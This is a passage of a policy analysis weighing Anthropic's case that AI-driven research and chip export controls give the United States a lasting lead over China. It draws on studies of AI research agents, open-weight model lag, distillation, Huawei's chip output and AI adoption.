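In mid-2026 an academic team led from Princeton ran an outside test. It asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave AI agents the questions, six days, thousands of dollars' worth of model use, and their own compute. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original researchers reviewed the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them on the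 basis of poor data. When criticised, they added caveats and carried on. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team's leaders acknowledge that they are well-known sceptics of runaway AI progress, and labs have released better models since. But the result fits OpenAI's own figures, in which agents do best where success is easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between work that is easy to check and open-ended research.

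How much that slows the loop depends on what else research needs. Suppose AI makes half of a lab's work a hundred times faster and doesn't affect the other half. The whole lab then works just under twice as fast, because the unaffected half still takes as long as before. If AI sped up nine-tenths of the work by the same amount, the lab would work about nine times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and *AI as Normal Technology* lists compute among the things that might stay slow.

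It is still unclear whether AI-run research will stall for lack of compute. A shortage would weaken the argument's third premise, because if thousands of automated researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments, progress will be slower than Anthropic expects and a lead will take longer to grow. But it would also strengthen the first two premises, because the lab with more chips would have a shorter wait.

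Chinese labs will have automated researchers too. Anthropic says they already use American models as research tools, and their own models are improving. The leader's growth rate is therefore unlikely to triple while the follower's stays the same, which is why the table raises both.

### How fast the lead leaks

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far each major open-weight model lagged behind closed models at its release. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a common index to when the open-weight model's weights came out. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had been released, so the lag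 had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

Three Chinese models are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a compounding lead. Their scores also seem to reflect real ability. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn that every benchmark is specific to its period, so no single set can compare models across the years. They still judge Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

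Raschka's method can understate the American lead, because labs may reach a score with a private model months before they release one. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected partners. Nobody outside the labs can say how long the private lead is, but it matters more for research than the public lead, because labs can use unreleased models in their own work.

Mozilla has an interest in open software, but its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on other people's data. It puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can finish. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though such trends often break.

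A doubling time of 5.5 months means a growth rate of about 1.5 a year. In the earlier model, a lag of 4.4 months could then arise in at least two ways. Chinese labs might advance by their own efforts at half the American rate and copy quickly, with c at about 1, or they might advance at 90% of the American rate and copy slowly, with c at about 0.2.

The effect of a crackdown on copying would depend on how much Chinese labs had relied on it. If the government cut copying by four-fifths, then after 18 months labs that had relied on it would be nearly 10 months behind, while labs that had done most of the work themselves would be less than 6 months behind. The lag would eventually reach about 12 months in both cases, the bottom of Anthropic's range, but in the second case that would take many years, until long after 2028.

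The forecast depends on how much Chinese labs rely on copying other companies' models (distillation), and most of the public evidence about that comes from companies that lose money by it. The Decoder reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher, who called distillation a shortcut, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it a "back door". These admissions from the Chinese side show that distillation is common, but not how much of Kimi K3's ability came from it.

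Even if distillation ended completely, competitors could still learn from leading labs in ways that chip rules don't restrict. Labs publish some of their research, staff move between companies, and released products show what is possible.

### Would the controls help China's chipmakers more?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that chip export controls have already failed. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening controls. They say the chip shortage may have pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient set of technologies and give its models away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of traffic among the top models in 2026.

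The traffic figure partly reflects low prices, and the gap might have closed altogether without the controls. Those three years also didn't test strict controls. Anthropic cites American officials and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia. The November 2026 rule is the first serious attempt to stop such overseas training, and its effects won't show for some time.

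The evidence on chipmaking favours Anthropic until about 2030. Beijing began spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, so it hardly needed them as a reason. Because the controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, Epoch expects China's leading chipmaker to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC for the rest of the decade. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of such memory in 2028, Epoch estimates that its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

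This weakens Huang's claim that a ban finances Huawei's growth. Huawei can't fill the orders it already has, so it gains little from more of them for now. Its bottlenecks are machines and memory, and the United States could keep restricting both even if it sold China finished chips. The effect Huang describes would take time. Profits and experience gained today might lead to better factories in the 2030s. He also has a point about software. In an analysis of Chinese hardware, Epoch AI describes the software for China's chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers there to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. Under a ban they have to use the Chinese software, and presumably some of them will fix its bugs.

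Selling China chips would have a large and immediate effect by comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours the controls but sells no AI models, estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Beijing has complicated both sides' arguments by discouraging Chinese companies from buying H200s, although these outperform the domestic chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser infer that China is not racing towards superhuman AI, since a country in such a race would take the better chip. The Chinese government evidently doesn't believe that the next two years will decide everything, though it could be wrong. But if it is willing to restrict imports to protect Huawei, then Huawei gets a sheltered market whatever Washington does, and it would be a mistake to give American controls all the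 blame or all the credit.

### What a year's lead would be worth

A lead of 12 months matters only if something important happens within those months. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who answered the paper in ChinAI, doubts that anything will. He says he has heard that human-level AI is two years away ever since he started working on AI policy in 2017. Amodei's 2025 essay gave the date as 2026 or 2027, and the 2026 paper, published 16 months later, gives 2028.

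That criticism of the forecast is fair. It does less damage to the first four premises, which require fast progress but no particular date, and progress since January 2025 has been fast. The claim of urgency is harder to defend. Anthropic writes that people may look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", but denies in the same paper that the competition has a finish line. Without a finish line, a lead has to be kept up year after year, and 2026 is special only if AI-run research is about to make leads much harder to reverse. The urgency therefore depends on the third premise, for which the evidence is mixed.

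The date also affects how much the possible harms of controls matter. Ding argues that controls may lead China to develop its own advanced chips and supply chains to rearrange themselves so that later controls don't work, and that these harms become more important if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. Epoch's reassuring forecasts for Huawei mostly stop around 2030. Someone who expects the decisive period in 2040 therefore has to consider harms that someone who expects it before 2030 can largely ignore.

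Ding also expects armies to take far longer to adopt AI than the "weeks" given in Anthropic's paper. He says that figure draws on a discussion of drone development in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role. Kapoor and colleagues apply a similar idea to society at large. They accept that AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They don't see such delays as permanent, and want institutions to reform so that the benefits come sooner.

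Anthropic's best reply comes from computer security, where one small team can use a new model without reorganising an army. The company reports that with Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker could presumably have found the same flaws as quickly. A few months' warning is useful in this field, and it doesn't require a lead that lasts two years or compounds. Ding isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and if it doesn't, the warning is worth less.

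Ding also questions whether a large American lead makes AI safer, though neither side has much evidence beyond theory. Anthropic thinks that labs in a close race will cut corners, and that China will be more willing to discuss safety if the United States is well ahead. Ding cites a theoretical study of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors increases the danger when capability is low but can reduce it when capability is high. He adds that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder.

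The size of the lead America needs depends partly on how quickly China adopts AI. Anthropic concedes that better models aren't enough, and that China could gain the advantage with slightly worse ones if it put them to use faster. Ding thinks this misjudges China. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, and his research finds that China's army lags well behind America's in using civilian technology. If he is right, the United States would keep an advantage even if Chinese models caught up, but if Anthropic is right about China's speed, a 12-month lead could be too short to help.
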